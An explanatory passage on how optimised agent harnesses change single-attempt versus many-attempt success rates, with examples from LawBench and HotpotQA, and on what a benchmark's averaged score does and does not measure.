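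On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a legal case, an optimised harness raised a small model's success rate by 25.1 percentage points. But the number of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. The new harness solved 49 of the original 53 cases and 7 others, and most of the 25-point gain came from the 49 cases that both harnesses could solve.

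The number of attempts allowed can change how a small model compares with a stronger one. On a single attempt, the small model with the new harness beat a larger model with the original harness by 16 points. The larger model caught up at around 11 attempts, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the cases, while the small model had solved 56%.

Some harnesses make new tasks solvable. One question in HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article 125 times, and answered correctly 122 times. But such gains were uncommon on the hardest questions. After 128 attempts, the optimised harnesses had solved 71% to 73% of them, compared with 71% for the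 original.

HarnessOpt-Bench averages three runs of each test case, so its gain measures how reliably an agent succeeds on the first attempt. This measure suits the firm because a customer normally asks a question once. It is less informative for a developer who plans to collect an agent's successful attempts as training examples, since one success in many attempts is enough. The saved score of each case can help distinguish an agent that has become more reliable from one that can answer new questions. If the firm runs the seed and the nominated candidate ten times on each of its 100 test questions, it can count the questions that only the candidate ever answers correctly.
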